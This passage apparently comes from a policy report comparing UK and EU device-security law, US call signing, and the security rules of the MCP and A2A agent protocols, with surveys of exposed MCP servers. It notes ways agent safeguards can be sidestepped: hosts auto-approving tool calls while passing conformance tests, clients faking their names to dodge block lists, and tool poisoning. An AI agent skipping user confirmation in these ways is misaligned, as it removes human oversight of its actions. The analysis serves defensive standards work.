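The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the UK regime. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes five enforcement actions the OPSS can take, starting with a notice requiring a business to comply. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

OPSS has shown little public sign of using these powers against makers of insecure devices. Its lists of enforcement actions for April to September 2025 and October 2025 to March 2026 group cases under construction products and product safety, with no heading for device security. OPSS may still have used the powers, because a device security case could appear under product safety and officials often settle matters informally.

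In 2025, more than a year after the law took effect, six of the 15 popular makers sampled on Amazon UK had no disclosure policy, which makes them candidates for enforcement. Some may sell only exempt products, but an official could check all six in an afternoon.

### How a European standard gets legal effect

The EU relies more on standards. Its law on radio equipment, which covers nearly anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, sets broad goals and leaves the detail to standards.

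1. The Commission activates a goal for certain products. In this case internet-connected devices have to avoid harming networks, protect personal data and, if they handle money, guard against fraud.
2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard that shows how to meet the goal.
3. It assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, sometimes with restrictions.
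4. A maker that follows the cited standard gets the presumption of conformity and can assess its own product. Without a cited standard to rely on, a maker of these devices has to pay a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a government.

The standards for the three goals are the three parts of EN 18031. They were late, and the EU postponed the rules by a year, to 1 August 2025. The Commission cited the standards in January 2025.

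### The password option

Press accounts at the time reported that the European Commission had restricted the standards because they let users go without a password. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) confirms this and contains several other restrictions.

| What EN 18031 contains | What the Commission decided |
|---|---|
| All parts let a maker allow users not to set or use any password | A product that allows this gets no presumption for the goal concerned |
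| Part 2 accepts several kinds of access control for toys and childcare devices, some of which may not suit control by parents | A product without parental or guardian control gets no presumption for the data-protection goal |
| Part 3 accepts any of four methods of securing updates on devices that handle money, including "others" | The assessment criteria give no presumption |
| All parts include "rationale" and "guidance" sections | These sections give no presumption |

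The Commission reasoned that a device with no password would leave the risk of unauthorised access unaddressed. If a maker lets users skip the password, the restriction removes the presumption of conformity for the whole goal, not just for the password clause. Suppose a maker of baby monitors follows every other requirement on data protection but lets parents skip the password. It can no longer rely on the standard to show that it protects personal data, and must go to a notified body.

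The drafters may have had sensible cases in mind, such as a lamp that holds no private data. If they had put those cases in a separate provision with a testable condition, the Commission could have judged that provision on its own. Instead, the option remains in the standard, and a maker that reads only the standard would not know that using the option has legal consequences.

The restriction on updates is harsher because makers cannot avoid it, whichever options they choose. The Commission considered none of the four methods sufficient alone for financial assets, so a maker of payment devices can follow the standard fully and still lack a presumption of conformity on updates.

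### The Cyber Resilience Act

EN 18031 will soon lose its role. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in October 2024, sets security requirements for almost all digital products, including software. It could cover commercial applications that run AI agents. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline, its *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, and its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 16.2.2026 repealing Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2026).

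| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Governments can start approving notified bodies under the act |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report exploited weaknesses and severe incidents |
| 18 November 2026 | First supporting standard published |
| 11 December 2027 | The act applies in full, and the radio equipment rules on cybersecurity end |

The reporting duty could take effect without a standard because the act itself contains the details. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for a severe incident.

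The standards are further behind. In August 2026 ETSI released final drafts for 17 kinds of product, such as browsers, routers and internet-connected toys. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that several of them require secure default settings, updates after sale and a machine-readable list of software components. ETSI expected to finish the standards in December. But *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an article from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports that on 10 November the Commission extended the deadlines for all the product-specific standards and some of the general ones by three months in total.

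A standard also doesn't gain legal effect just by being published. The standard published on 18 November sets out general principles for managing security over a product's life, and IBF Solutions reports no plans to cite it in the *Official Journal*. Of the general standards, only the one on handling vulnerabilities was expected to be cited. The standard on general technical controls was due by 30 October 2027, six weeks before manufacturers must comply.

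These delays affect who can assess their own products. The maker of a product that the act classes as "important", such as a browser or password manager, can self-assess only by applying cited standards or one of two official alternatives. At the end of July 2026, cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) noted that no such standard had yet been cited for any product. If that doesn't change in time, many of these makers will have to use notified bodies, even if they would willingly have followed a standard.

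### Signed telephone calls

The United States has gone further with phone calls and ordered companies to run a specific protocol. A caller can make caller ID display any number, just as the sender of an email can put any address in the From line. STIR, which the IETF published in 2018, lets phone companies sign the number. SHAKEN is a profile of STIR that American industry bodies wrote for their own networks.

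1. When Alice calls Bob, her phone company creates a short signed record containing both numbers and the time.
2. The record also gives a level of confidence. A means that the company knows Alice and knows she may use the number, B that it knows only who she is, and C that it knows only where the call entered its network.
3. The record travels with the call. Bob's company checks the signature, then can show Bob a mark or use the result in its spam filter.

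Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN from 30 June 2021. Most small companies had until June 2023. The mandate applied only to the parts of a network that use internet technology to carry calls. Older equipment cannot carry STIR/SHAKEN's signed record, so the FCC exempted it as long as companies either upgraded it or worked on an alternative.

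The exemption weakened the mandate even for calls that travel mostly over newer equipment, because one old link anywhere along the route removes the signature. If a call passes between companies three times and a quarter of those connections use older technology, only 42% of signed calls would arrive with their signatures (0.75³). TransNexus, a company that sells call-authentication software, found that about 40% of calls arrived signed in 2024, three years after the main deadline, though some of the rest had never been signed. In April 2025 the FCC proposed ending the exemption, saying that methods now exist for carrying signatures separately from calls.

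The effect of signatures on unwanted calls is disputed. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion automated calls in 2019, 45.9 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed call centres, 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. But complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about such calls fell from 3.4 million in the 2021 financial year to 1.1 million in 2024. YouMail's total includes wanted calls, such as pharmacy reminders, so it could stay level while scams declined. Complaints could also fall because people stop answering unknown numbers or stop reporting unwanted calls. Neither series isolates the effect of signatures, and regulators also fined callers and blocked some routes over the same period.

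Signing can't do much by itself, because the rules don't require Bob's company to refuse unsigned calls. Most calls arrive unsigned, so the company faces the same problem Bob did with unsigned email, except that here the law provides for signing but leaves refusal optional. Since October 2024, France has required its operators to cut off calls that display French numbers and fail authentication, with exceptions for cases such as roaming mobiles.

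A signature can also be false. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in a primary. The calls displayed a local political figure's number, yet the phone company Lingo Telecom had signed them at level A. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million.

The FCC also has a blunter tool, a public database where phone companies must register their plans for stopping illegal calls. Other phone companies may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't in it. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies. A removed company loses its connections immediately, much as non-compliant mail is refused by Gmail, except that a public authority decides who is refused.

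### Does the law freeze the standard?

The British regulations still refer to version 2.1.1 of EN 303 645, from June 2020, although ETSI published a newer version in 2024. The old reference matters less because the regulations also state each duty in their own words, and a maker can comply with those directly. Ministers have already amended the regulations to accept the Asian labels. They could update the version in the same way, and must publish a review by April 2029.

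The EU can replace a cited standard without changing the law, so the standard isn't frozen, but makers depend on a slow process they can't control. The radio equipment rules will have applied for only 28 months when they end, and the Commission then plans to delete its references to EN 18031. The new general standards build on EN 18031, so makers won't have to start again, but they will have to redo the paperwork.

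Protocols for AI agents change so fast that a law requiring a particular technical method would soon become outdated. A law could last through several versions of a protocol if it instead required a result, such as that servers refuse callers whose identity they can't verify.

### Do large firms gain?

An outside assessment costs about the same however many units a maker sells. If it costs €20,000, that adds €20 to each of 1,000 devices but two cents to each of a million. Delays in citing standards therefore hurt small makers most, because self-assessment is cheaper. The British duties are much lighter. In a day, a small company can set up a mailbox for fault reports and publish how long it will provide updates, though it must also prepare a statement of compliance for each product and keep it for at least ten years.

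Exempting small firms can leave out the ones causing much of the harm. The FCC gave small phone companies two extra years to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, then shortened the extension for those without their own lines because those companies originated a disproportionate share of illegal automated calls. It is better to give small firms free tools or a simpler way to prove compliance, because the protection stays in place.

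### Do makers comply only on paper?

The survey of disclosure policies provides good evidence for this objection. Many new adopters keep their policy among the legal notices on their websites rather than in the standard locations where security researchers look. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but the link no longer worked in 2025. Life360, which makes Tile trackers, had a contact file that had expired almost three years earlier.

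Even a working reporting policy does little good if the organisation mishandles the reports it receives. In 2018 a researcher followed the City of York Council's advertised procedure to report that an app exposed users' personal data. The council reported the researcher to the police, who found no offence.

The duty still has some value, because a researcher who finds a fault is better off with an address to report it to. But counting policies only encourages makers to publish them. A regulator would learn more by sending each maker a harmless test report and recording how long the reply took. Similarly, an auditor could test phone companies by trying to get a level A signature for a number that the auditor has no right to use.

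### Drafting provisions that a regulator can adopt

Regulators adopt standards in pieces, so each requirement needs to make sense on its own. The UK could pick four provisions from EN 303 645 because each had its own number and stated one duty. A drafter can check a provision by copying it onto a blank page and asking whether a manufacturer, a tester and a judge would all know what it requires.

The examples below apply the lessons of these cases to rules for agents.

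| Draft wording | The difficulty for a regulator | Wording it could adopt |
|---|---|---|
| "The operator shall publish how long it keeps activity records" | One day would comply | "The operator shall keep activity records for at least 180 days" |
| "The host shall ask the user to approve payments, unless the user has turned this off" | The option could cost the product its presumption, as with passwords | "The host shall ask the user to approve every payment", with any exception in a separate provision that has a limit, such as payments under €10 |
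| "Updates shall be protected by signatures, a secure connection or another method" | The weakest method, or an unknown one, is enough | "The product shall install only updates that carry the maker's valid signature" |

Each provision should name who must act, so that a regulator knows whom to fine. The British code did this by marking each guideline as applying to device makers, service providers, app developers or retailers. In an agent system, the same failure could be the fault of the host application's developer, the server's operator or the company that uses the agent.

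A standard's explanations belong in an annex. The Commission excluded the "rationale" and "guidance" sections of EN 18031 from the presumption of conformity, so any requirement a drafter had left there would have lost its legal effect.

Exemptions need an end date and a rule for what happens where exempt and non-exempt systems meet. For STIR/SHAKEN, the rules could have set a final year for older equipment and, until then, required the last company before an old link to send the signed record by another route. A law that requires one side to send proof should also specify what the other side must do when the proof is missing, even if that second requirement takes effect two years later.

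Finally, the drafters should show the regulator the text before finishing it, with a list of every option and the reason for each. The Commission's objection to the password option fits in two sentences, and CEN and CENELEC, which wrote EN 18031, could have dealt with it in a draft.

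## What the agent protocols now require

The MCP and A2A specifications contain many security rules marked MUST, but most of them apply only if a developer chooses to support an optional feature. Counting the MUSTs therefore overstates what the protocols require of every product.

### MCP's authorization rules since 2024

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), authorization means confirming whom a client acts for and deciding what it may do. The first version of the specification, dated 5 November 2024, had no rules for this and left clients and servers to agree on their own. The project then drafted an authorization chapter with the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", which appears in the revisions of March 2025, June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July 2026 revision as the fifth release.

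| Revision | Authorization | Main rules for products that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Not covered | None |
| 26 March 2025 | OPTIONAL | Use OAuth 2.1 for servers reached over HTTP |
| 18 June 2025 | OPTIONAL | The client names the server each access token is for, and the server checks this |
| 25 November 2025 | OPTIONAL | A new way for clients to register is recommended, and the old way becomes a MAY |
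| 28 July 2026 | OPTIONAL | The client checks who sent a login reply, and the old way of registering is deprecated |

The login company Descope, in *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, calls the June 2025 changes an overhaul. The changes deal with access tokens that reach the wrong server. Suppose Alice's assistant uses a calendar server and a payroll server that trust the same login system. If the payroll server accepted any valid token from that system, a dishonest calendar server could use the token it received to read Alice's payslips. Since June 2025, clients have had to name the intended server when they request a token, and servers have had to refuse tokens meant for another server. WorkOS reports that many products still omit both steps.

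Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, authorization servers SHOULD now put their name in login replies. The revision notes that a later version is expected to change this to a MUST. The notice is useful to developers, but it gives no date, so they can't plan the work.

### Why some guides call OAuth mandatory

Not every MCP server needs OAuth, though developers can easily get the impression that all do. Whether a server must check that a token was intended for it depends on two earlier choices, but *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, for example, describes the check as one that every conformant server has had to run since June 2025.

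The July 2026 text makes support for authorization OPTIONAL and introduces the detailed rules with the words "When supported". A few paragraphs later it requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, and a reader who starts there will miss that this applies only when authorization is supported.

The second choice is whether to use MCP's own authorization framework. HTTP servers that support authorization SHOULD follow the authorization chapter, but they are not required to. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also lets clients and servers negotiate a custom scheme. OAuth 2.1 is therefore mandatory only for products that support authorization and use MCP's framework for it.

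| Server | Does it conform? |
|---|---|
| A public weather server that asks nobody to log in | Yes |
| A company server that gives each customer a fixed password for its own login scheme | Yes, if the company has a valid reason to depart from the SHOULD |
| A server that follows the OAuth rules but accepts tokens meant for other servers | No |
| A program on the user's laptop that reads its password from the computer's settings | Yes, and the specification recommends this over OAuth |

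The third server is the only one that breaks the authorization rules, even though it checks callers more carefully than the first. A developer who adds authorization must follow rules that they could have avoided by leaving it out.

The overview is also confusing because it states that HTTP implementations SHOULD conform to the authorization chapter, without repeating "when supported". WorkOS accordingly, and sensibly, advises implementing authorization on HTTP servers, but a vendor can cite the chapter itself and treat the whole feature as optional.

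Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires every server that offers tools to "implement proper access controls". An owner could reasonably argue that letting everyone in is proper for a weather server, but not for a payroll server, and the page gives testers no way to decide which servers must restrict access.

### What binds once a product supports authorization

The July 2026 chapter divides the work among the three parties to a login.

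| Party | MUST | SHOULD |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server | Publish where its authorization server is, check every token, refuse invalid or expired ones, never pass tokens on | Tell a refused client which permissions it needs |
| Client | Send a token with every request, name the server it is for, check the sender's name in a login reply when there is one | Ask only for the permissions it needs |
| Authorization server | Implement OAuth 2.1 and publish a description of how to use it | Include its name in login replies |

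Most of the rules on identity are mandatory (MUST), but the rule that limits a client's permissions is only recommended (SHOULD). If a server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs, the client is advised to ask for all the permissions the server lists. The Model Context Protocol text of November 2025 explained that general-purpose clients can rarely judge which permissions they need, and that asking for everything at once causes users less trouble. The server is supposed to keep the list short, but if it lists too many permissions, every agent can get more access than it needs even when clients follow the recommendation.

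MCP is stricter about PKCE than OAuth was for most of its history. The November 2025 specification requires a client to stop the login if the authorization server doesn't declare support for PKCE. An older OAuth client would have continued without the protection.

### Duties placed on host applications

The host application is the only part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that deals directly with the user, so the duties on consent fall mainly on its developer. As of November 2025, the introduction to the MCP specification stated that hosts must get explicit consent before exposing a user's data to a server, and must not send that data elsewhere without consent. Both rules use a lower-case "must", as does the rule on consent before tool calls.

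The July 2026 page on tools uses the capitalized SHOULD, which is weaker than MUST, for human oversight. A person SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call. Clients SHOULD also ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user what data they are about to send, and keep a log of tool use for audits. On the same page, servers MUST validate what they receive, limit how often clients can call a tool, and clean up what they return.

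One tool-safety rule is mandatory for clients. A server can attach annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. Clients MUST treat these annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. A host would therefore break the specification if it skipped confirmation whenever an unknown server labelled its own tool harmless.

The protocol can't check much of this. When a server asks for more input before it acts, the client resends the request with the answer attached, and the server sees only that answer. If the server asks "Delete 3 files?" and receives "accept", it can't tell whether Alice clicked a button or the host replied automatically.

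A server also cannot reliably exclude hosts known to skip confirmation. Clients SHOULD state their name and version in each request, but the name is self-reported, and the overview warns against using it for security decisions. A host could evade a server's block list by giving another name.

A server operator who needs to be sure the user approved a payment can get that approval outside the host, for example by sending the user to the bank's own page. This works for a few high-value actions, but users wouldn't tolerate it for every tool call, so most confirmation still depends on the host's developer.

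### Extensions and the right to refuse

An MCP feature outside the core specification can become an extension. *Extensions* (Alexander, 2025) sets out the framework, known as Specification Enhancement Proposal 2133 (SEP-2133). Each extension has an identifier made of a reversed web domain and a name, such as io.modelcontextprotocol/oauth-client-credentials. The domain prevents two companies from using the same identifier for different extensions.

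Client and server then find out whether they share an extension.

1. The client lists the extensions it supports in every request. The server lists its own in reply to a discovery request, which a client may skip.
2. If both support the extension, they can use it.
3. If only one does, that side must either carry on under the core rules or refuse with an error.

A server may reject clients that lack an extension it considers mandatory, and Alexander gives a required authentication extension as an example. The error must list what is missing, so the client's developer knows what to add. The right to reject clients matters for safety extensions because, if the server continues without the extension, a client can avoid the extra check by not listing it.

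The framework's other rules favour leaving extensions out. A developer kit can reach full conformance without supporting any, and a kit that includes one must keep it disabled until a developer turns it on. These rules are reasonable for an interactive chart or an experimental feature, but for a safety feature they put kit maintainers in the same position as domain registrars, who could each prevent a willing domain owner from using DNSSEC.

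Model Context Protocol's *Extensions Overview* lists two authorization features that are extensions.

| Extension | What it does |
|---|---|
| OAuth Client Credentials | Lets a program log in as itself, with no user present |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Lets an organisation control access centrally |

The first is the natural way to identify an agent that works overnight with no user to supervise it, yet this standard login method is an optional addition that kits leave off.

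A regulator or industry body might want to require several extensions together as a profile. SEP-2133 defers support for profiles and for dependencies between extensions. A hospital group could still publish a list of extensions and tell its suppliers to refuse clients without them, but each supplier would have to check for each extension separately.

The Model Context Protocol project tightened its process for finalizing extensions in September 2026. According to its *MCP Extensions*, an extension now passes through experimental and beta stages. To become stable, it needs a conformance test and two independent implementations that work together, one on each side. Each beta extension must also state whether it is meant to remain an extension or join the core. These requirements are close to the maturity test a drafter would want before writing MUST. However, the published rules set no deadline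 for leaving beta, so a protection could stay there for as many years as PKCE remained optional in OAuth.

SEP-2133 required a new identifier when an extension's maintainers made an incompatible change, but under the new rules the extension usually keeps its old one. A beta extension should instead carry a revision label, and a peer that doesn't recognise the label should leave the extension off. An update on one side can therefore disable a safety check unless the other side refuses to continue without it.

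### What the conformance tests cover

The Model Context Protocol project maintains a set of automated tests that anyone can run. Under a rule it adopted in 2026, a proposal that changes observable behaviour can't become final until tests for it exist. The proposal's sponsor must also complete a file that lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, with either the test that covers it or the reason it has no test.

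The tests cover only what another program can observe, such as messages, error codes and login redirects. Rules about what a client shows its user can be listed in the file as exclusions, and a failed SHOULD produces only a warning. The recommendation to ask for confirmation is both a SHOULD and a rule about what the client shows its user, so a host could approve every tool call automatically and still pass.

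The file is still useful because it makes the gaps public. According to the proposal, ten MUSTs with eight exclusions would be a warning sign that a rule is hard to test or that the author gave up early. Anyone drafting an agent standard could easily add such a file. The file requirement doesn't apply to proposals finished before it took effect, which leaves much of the authorization chapter exempt.

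The Model Context Protocol project also uses test results to help decide the tier of each official developer kit. Tier 1 requires a 100% pass rate, Tier 2 requires 80%, and Tier 3 has no minimum. The project's SDK Working Group assigns the tiers and may demote a Tier 1 kit if any test fails continuously for four weeks.

Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* shows how the official PHP kit performed in an August 2026 audit. The kit passed all 67 tests of its server functions but only 10 of 50 tests as a client. It failed 38 of the 39 scored authorization scenarios and stayed in Tier 3. The maintainers had listed these failures in advance, so developers could have looked them up.

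Tier 1 kits must implement every core feature that isn't experimental, including optional ones. Authorization is therefore close to mandatory to implement for the best-supported kits, though it is optional for the servers developers build with them. This resembles the IETF's old security policy and has the same weakness. A company can build a server on a Tier 1 kit, never turn authorization on, and still truthfully say that its kit passed every test.

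### Retiring features and old versions

Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* classifies each feature as Active, Deprecated or Removed. At least twelve months must pass between deprecation and removal, and removal requires a separate decision. The project deprecated the old method of client registration on 28 July 2026, so it can't remove that method before late July 2027.

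Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists the protocol's Logging feature as deprecated. That feature sends a server's technical messages to the client and was never an audit record, so deprecating it removes less protection than it may seem to. The document's suggested replacements include OpenTelemetry, a common system for tracing software. The July revision also standardized the names of the fields that let operators match one request's traces across several systems, but using those fields is optional.

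A new requirement doesn't apply to products that stay on an old revision. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) lets a server support both old and new versions, so a client could avoid a new requirement by requesting an older version. But each request now includes its version, and a server may refuse any version. A large server operator could therefore announce a date after which it will accept only versions with the protection, as Gmail did for email.

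### Who should guard the launch of local servers?

Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer, and the host starts them with a command from a configuration file. OX Security reported that the official software development kits run this command without checking it. It wanted the kits changed, because one fix there would apply to every product built on them, but Anthropic left the safeguards to host developers.

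The Model Context Protocol project had already put part of the duty on hosts. Its index of proposals includes one from July 2025 on security requirements for installing local servers. Its security guidance requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the whole command it will run, warn that the command could be dangerous and wait for the user's approval. This helps users who can understand the command, but many people who install an assistant can't.

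Changing the kits would have drawbacks. The feature exists to start programs, so the kits can't forbid that entirely. They could keep a list of allowed commands, but local servers often start through general-purpose tools that can run almost any software. The list would stop little if it included those tools, but leaving them out would break servers that work today. Suppose 5,000 local servers are in use and 4% start in a way the list doesn't allow. The update would disable 200 servers at once, and their users might stay on the old kit. The change also wouldn't protect products that don't use the official kits.

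Anthropic has a point that only the host can identify where a configuration came from, and a file the user wrote deserves more trust than one that arrived with a downloaded project. But the email cases suggest that leaving thousands of developers to add the same safeguard will produce very uneven results. As a compromise, the kits could block any local server from starting until the host supplies an approval step. Host developers would still control how to ask for approval, and if they forgot the step, the server would fail to start instead of leaving the user exposed. The twelve-month window is long enough for existing hosts to make the small change this would require.

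### What A2A 1.0 requires

A2A also has a strict authentication rule that depends on optional declarations. A server must authenticate every incoming request according to the requirements declared in its agent card, but the card's fields for listing login methods and specifying which ones a caller must use are both optional. An agent whose card declares no requirements can accept requests from anyone and still conform to the specification.

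Production systems must encrypt their connections, and servers must check every operation to confirm that the caller is allowed to perform it. The agent's operator sets these permissions, so the value of the check depends on how carefully the operator sets them.

An agent card MAY carry a digital signature, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. When a client fetches the card directly from the agent's own website, HTTPS already shows which site it came from. A signature matters more when the card comes from a directory, because whoever runs the directory could change the card. But that person could also remove the signature, and an unsigned card is still valid. The client then can't tell whether the signature was removed or never existed, unless it has some other way to know that this agent always signs.

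In A2A, an agent's card flags the extensions the agent requires, so a client can see them before its first request. Each request lists the extensions the client will use, and the server can reject a request that omits a required one. MCP has no general flag for required extensions, so a client may learn that one is mandatory only when the server rejects its request.

### Who decides on changes

The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both protocols since A2A moved there in August 2026, but it doesn't write them. When MCP joined, its maintainers said the foundation's governing board would control budgets, membership and the admission of new projects, while each project would control its own technical direction.

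The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project requires each proposal to have a sponsor, either a working group or the Core Maintainers, before formal review begins. Proposals outside the current roadmap wait longer and face a higher bar. The Core Maintainers, a small group, have the final say on proposals. Governance rules from July 2025 also let the project's lead maintainers veto a decision. A2A has a technical steering committee, whose first members came from companies including Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business.

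This gives a few people more power than anyone has in the IETF, which decides by rough consensus. The process can be quick. For example, a single revision of MCP replaced the way clients and servers connect. But Alexander wrote that the Core Maintainers often take months to review changes, which is one reason extension maintainers can approve most of their own. An outsider who wants authorization to be mandatory can write the proposal, but must persuade someone to sponsor it before it gets a formal review.

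### Safety features by requirement level

The table covers the MCP revision of July 2026 and A2A 1.0. "Conditional" marks a duty that depends on an earlier choice by the developer.

| Feature | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticating the caller | Optional. Conditional MUST to check every token | Conditional MUST to check every request against declared requirements, which are optional |
| Limiting permissions | MUST have "proper" access controls for tools. SHOULD request only what is needed | MUST check permission on every operation, within limits the operator sets |
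| Human confirmation | SHOULD, for the host | Optional. An agent can pause and ask |
| Activity records | SHOULD, for the client | SHOULD, for the server |
| Stopping a long-running task | Optional extension | Core operation, but the attempt may fail |
| Encrypted connections | Conditional MUST for login | MUST in production |
| Proof that a description is genuine | None for tools. MUST distrust annotations from untrusted servers | Signature optional. SHOULD verify before trusting a card |
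| Refusing a peer that lacks a mandatory extension | Allowed | Allowed, and the card shows the requirement in advance |

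## What deployed agent servers do, and how far the history carries over

MCP lets each server's operator decide whether to authenticate callers. Researchers' early estimates of the share of servers open to anyone range from zero to about 40%, depending on where they looked.

### Four in ten visible servers ask for no login

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for servers that anyone can reach over the internet. They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index connected machines rather than web pages, for text typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server should. Two of the researchers checked a random 100 by hand and found one mistake.

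| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static key, a fixed password | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40.55% figure overstates the danger. The researchers checked a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations that didn't seem to hold anything sensitive. But one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Its owner had meant it for internal use only, the situation Schiller warned about in 2002.

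The search engines also miss servers on private networks and may miss those behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which relay traffic for many websites. Each server counts equally, whether it is a hobbyist's abandoned experiment or has a million users.

### The 119 servers with flaws

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well servers had implemented OAuth. To test at scale, they needed servers that let new clients register automatically through dynamic client registration, a method MCP deprecated in July 2026.

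| Stage | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Live MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Use OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertise dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Remain after removing duplicates and servers that needed no login | 699 |
| Allow a complete test | 119 |

All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 115 of them (96.6%) had a flaw in client registration. The most common flaw was accepting any return address (where the server sends the result of a login) from an unknown client. PKCE was missing or weakened on 81 servers, and consent pages on 72 didn't show the return address. Less common flaws included accepting unregistered clients and accepting the same login code twice.

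MCP requires clients to check that a server declares PKCE support, but this check doesn't reveal weak enforcement, because a server can declare support and still accept logins without PKCE.

The 96.6% applies to a small and unusual group of 119 servers. All of them offered dynamic registration, which 1,310 of the OAuth servers didn't advertise. The researchers also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, whose operators were probably more careful than average. Bucknall and colleagues quote the figure without mentioning this selection.

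Flaws are also common in OAuth outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. The testers could get around PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers in the newer study. MCP servers may well be worse, but finding a flaw on every server tested is close to what one would expect from OAuth's record.

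### One hosting platform's default

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) draws its servers from the official MCP registry and the directory run by Smithery, a company that also hosts the servers it lists.

| | Smithery | Official registry |
|---|---|---|
| Servers tried | 150 | 29 |
| Reachable | 56 | 20 |
| Demanded authentication | 53 | 10 |
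| Open to anyone | 0 | 7 |
| Failed during connection | 3 | 3 |

Smithery goes further than MCP requires by putting a shared login gateway in front of every server it hosts, so operators get authentication without setting it up. It made this decision for all its customers, as the hosting company did when it added DANE to more than a million domains.

Sohail cautions that operators who choose Smithery may be more careful to begin with, which could explain part of the gap. But even a careful group would probably include someone who left a server open, and Sohail found none, so the shared gateway is the more likely explanation. The sample is small, though, and its 56 Smithery servers reflect one company's policy, so they can't show what hosting platforms do in general.

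The date of the measurement is also unclear. Sohail gives June 2025, but the Model Context Protocol (2025) project didn't launch the official registry until 8 September that year, and Sohail cites a 2026 version of the scanning software. We therefore can't use the results to determine whether authentication has become more or less common.

Authentication also kept Sohail from checking most of the servers for tool poisoning. The scanning software looks for it by reading a server's tool descriptions, but 63 of the 76 reachable servers (82.9%) required a login first. The seven open servers all passed, but seven is far too few to draw conclusions about the rest. Sohail suggests a public, signed log of tool descriptions, which researchers could inspect without an account. Clients could also compare the logged description with the one they receive.

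Of the 76 reachable servers in Sohail's data, 65 were on the network of Cloudflare, a large content delivery provider. If search engines tend to miss such servers, the larger study by Zhou and colleagues may have undercounted servers that require a login.

### Other scans

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned for MCP servers four times in July 2026, confirmed 640 and tested 414. The main result is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. However, Padilla left out servers that rejected the opening messages and reports testing only servers that required no authentication, so a high figure was almost inevitable. Padilla also counts servers with static keys as lacking OAuth. Counted that way, 69.55% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample would lack it. A more useful result is that 106 of 464 servers in the 21 July scan offered their tools without requiring any credential.

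Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, read the servers' code instead of contacting them. Kraishan could get code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers that the official registry listed in August 2026. Automated checks flagged 9.57% of these 14,353 for exposing an unauthenticated service to a network. A manual review of 42 of these findings confirmed 30, which lowers the estimate to about 6.8%. Kraishan blames defaults in the templates and frameworks that developers start from. Typical examples accept connections from any network, accept requests from any website, or have authentication explicitly switched off.

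| Study | Servers examined | Share open without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 found through search engines | 40.55% |
| Sohail | 20 reachable servers from the official registry | 35% |
| Padilla | 464 found through 11 sources, 21 July 2026 | 23% |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers in the official registry | About 6.8% |
| Sohail | 56 reachable servers on Smithery | 0% |

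Kraishan's figure is low partly because many servers in the registry run only on the user's own computer. Reading code also can't show whether a hosting company has added protection or an operator has switched it off. For servers reachable over the internet and outside platforms that require a login, between a fifth and two fifths seems a fair estimate. The share of traffic going to open servers could be much smaller, but none of the four studies measured it.

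Much less is known about A2A. For *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains for an agent card at the standard address and found 310 valid ones. Many organisations back the protocol, so much of its use is probably inside companies or through private directories, where this method can't find it. The researchers don't report how many of the 310 cards declared login requirements or carried a signature.

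### How fast servers change

A missing protection is easier to add later if servers move quickly to each new revision of MCP, but the evidence on whether they do is indirect. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that 194 of 341 clients used SSE, a connection method that MCP had replaced earlier that year. By August 2026, only 308 of the 14,353 servers in Kraishan's scan declared SSE.

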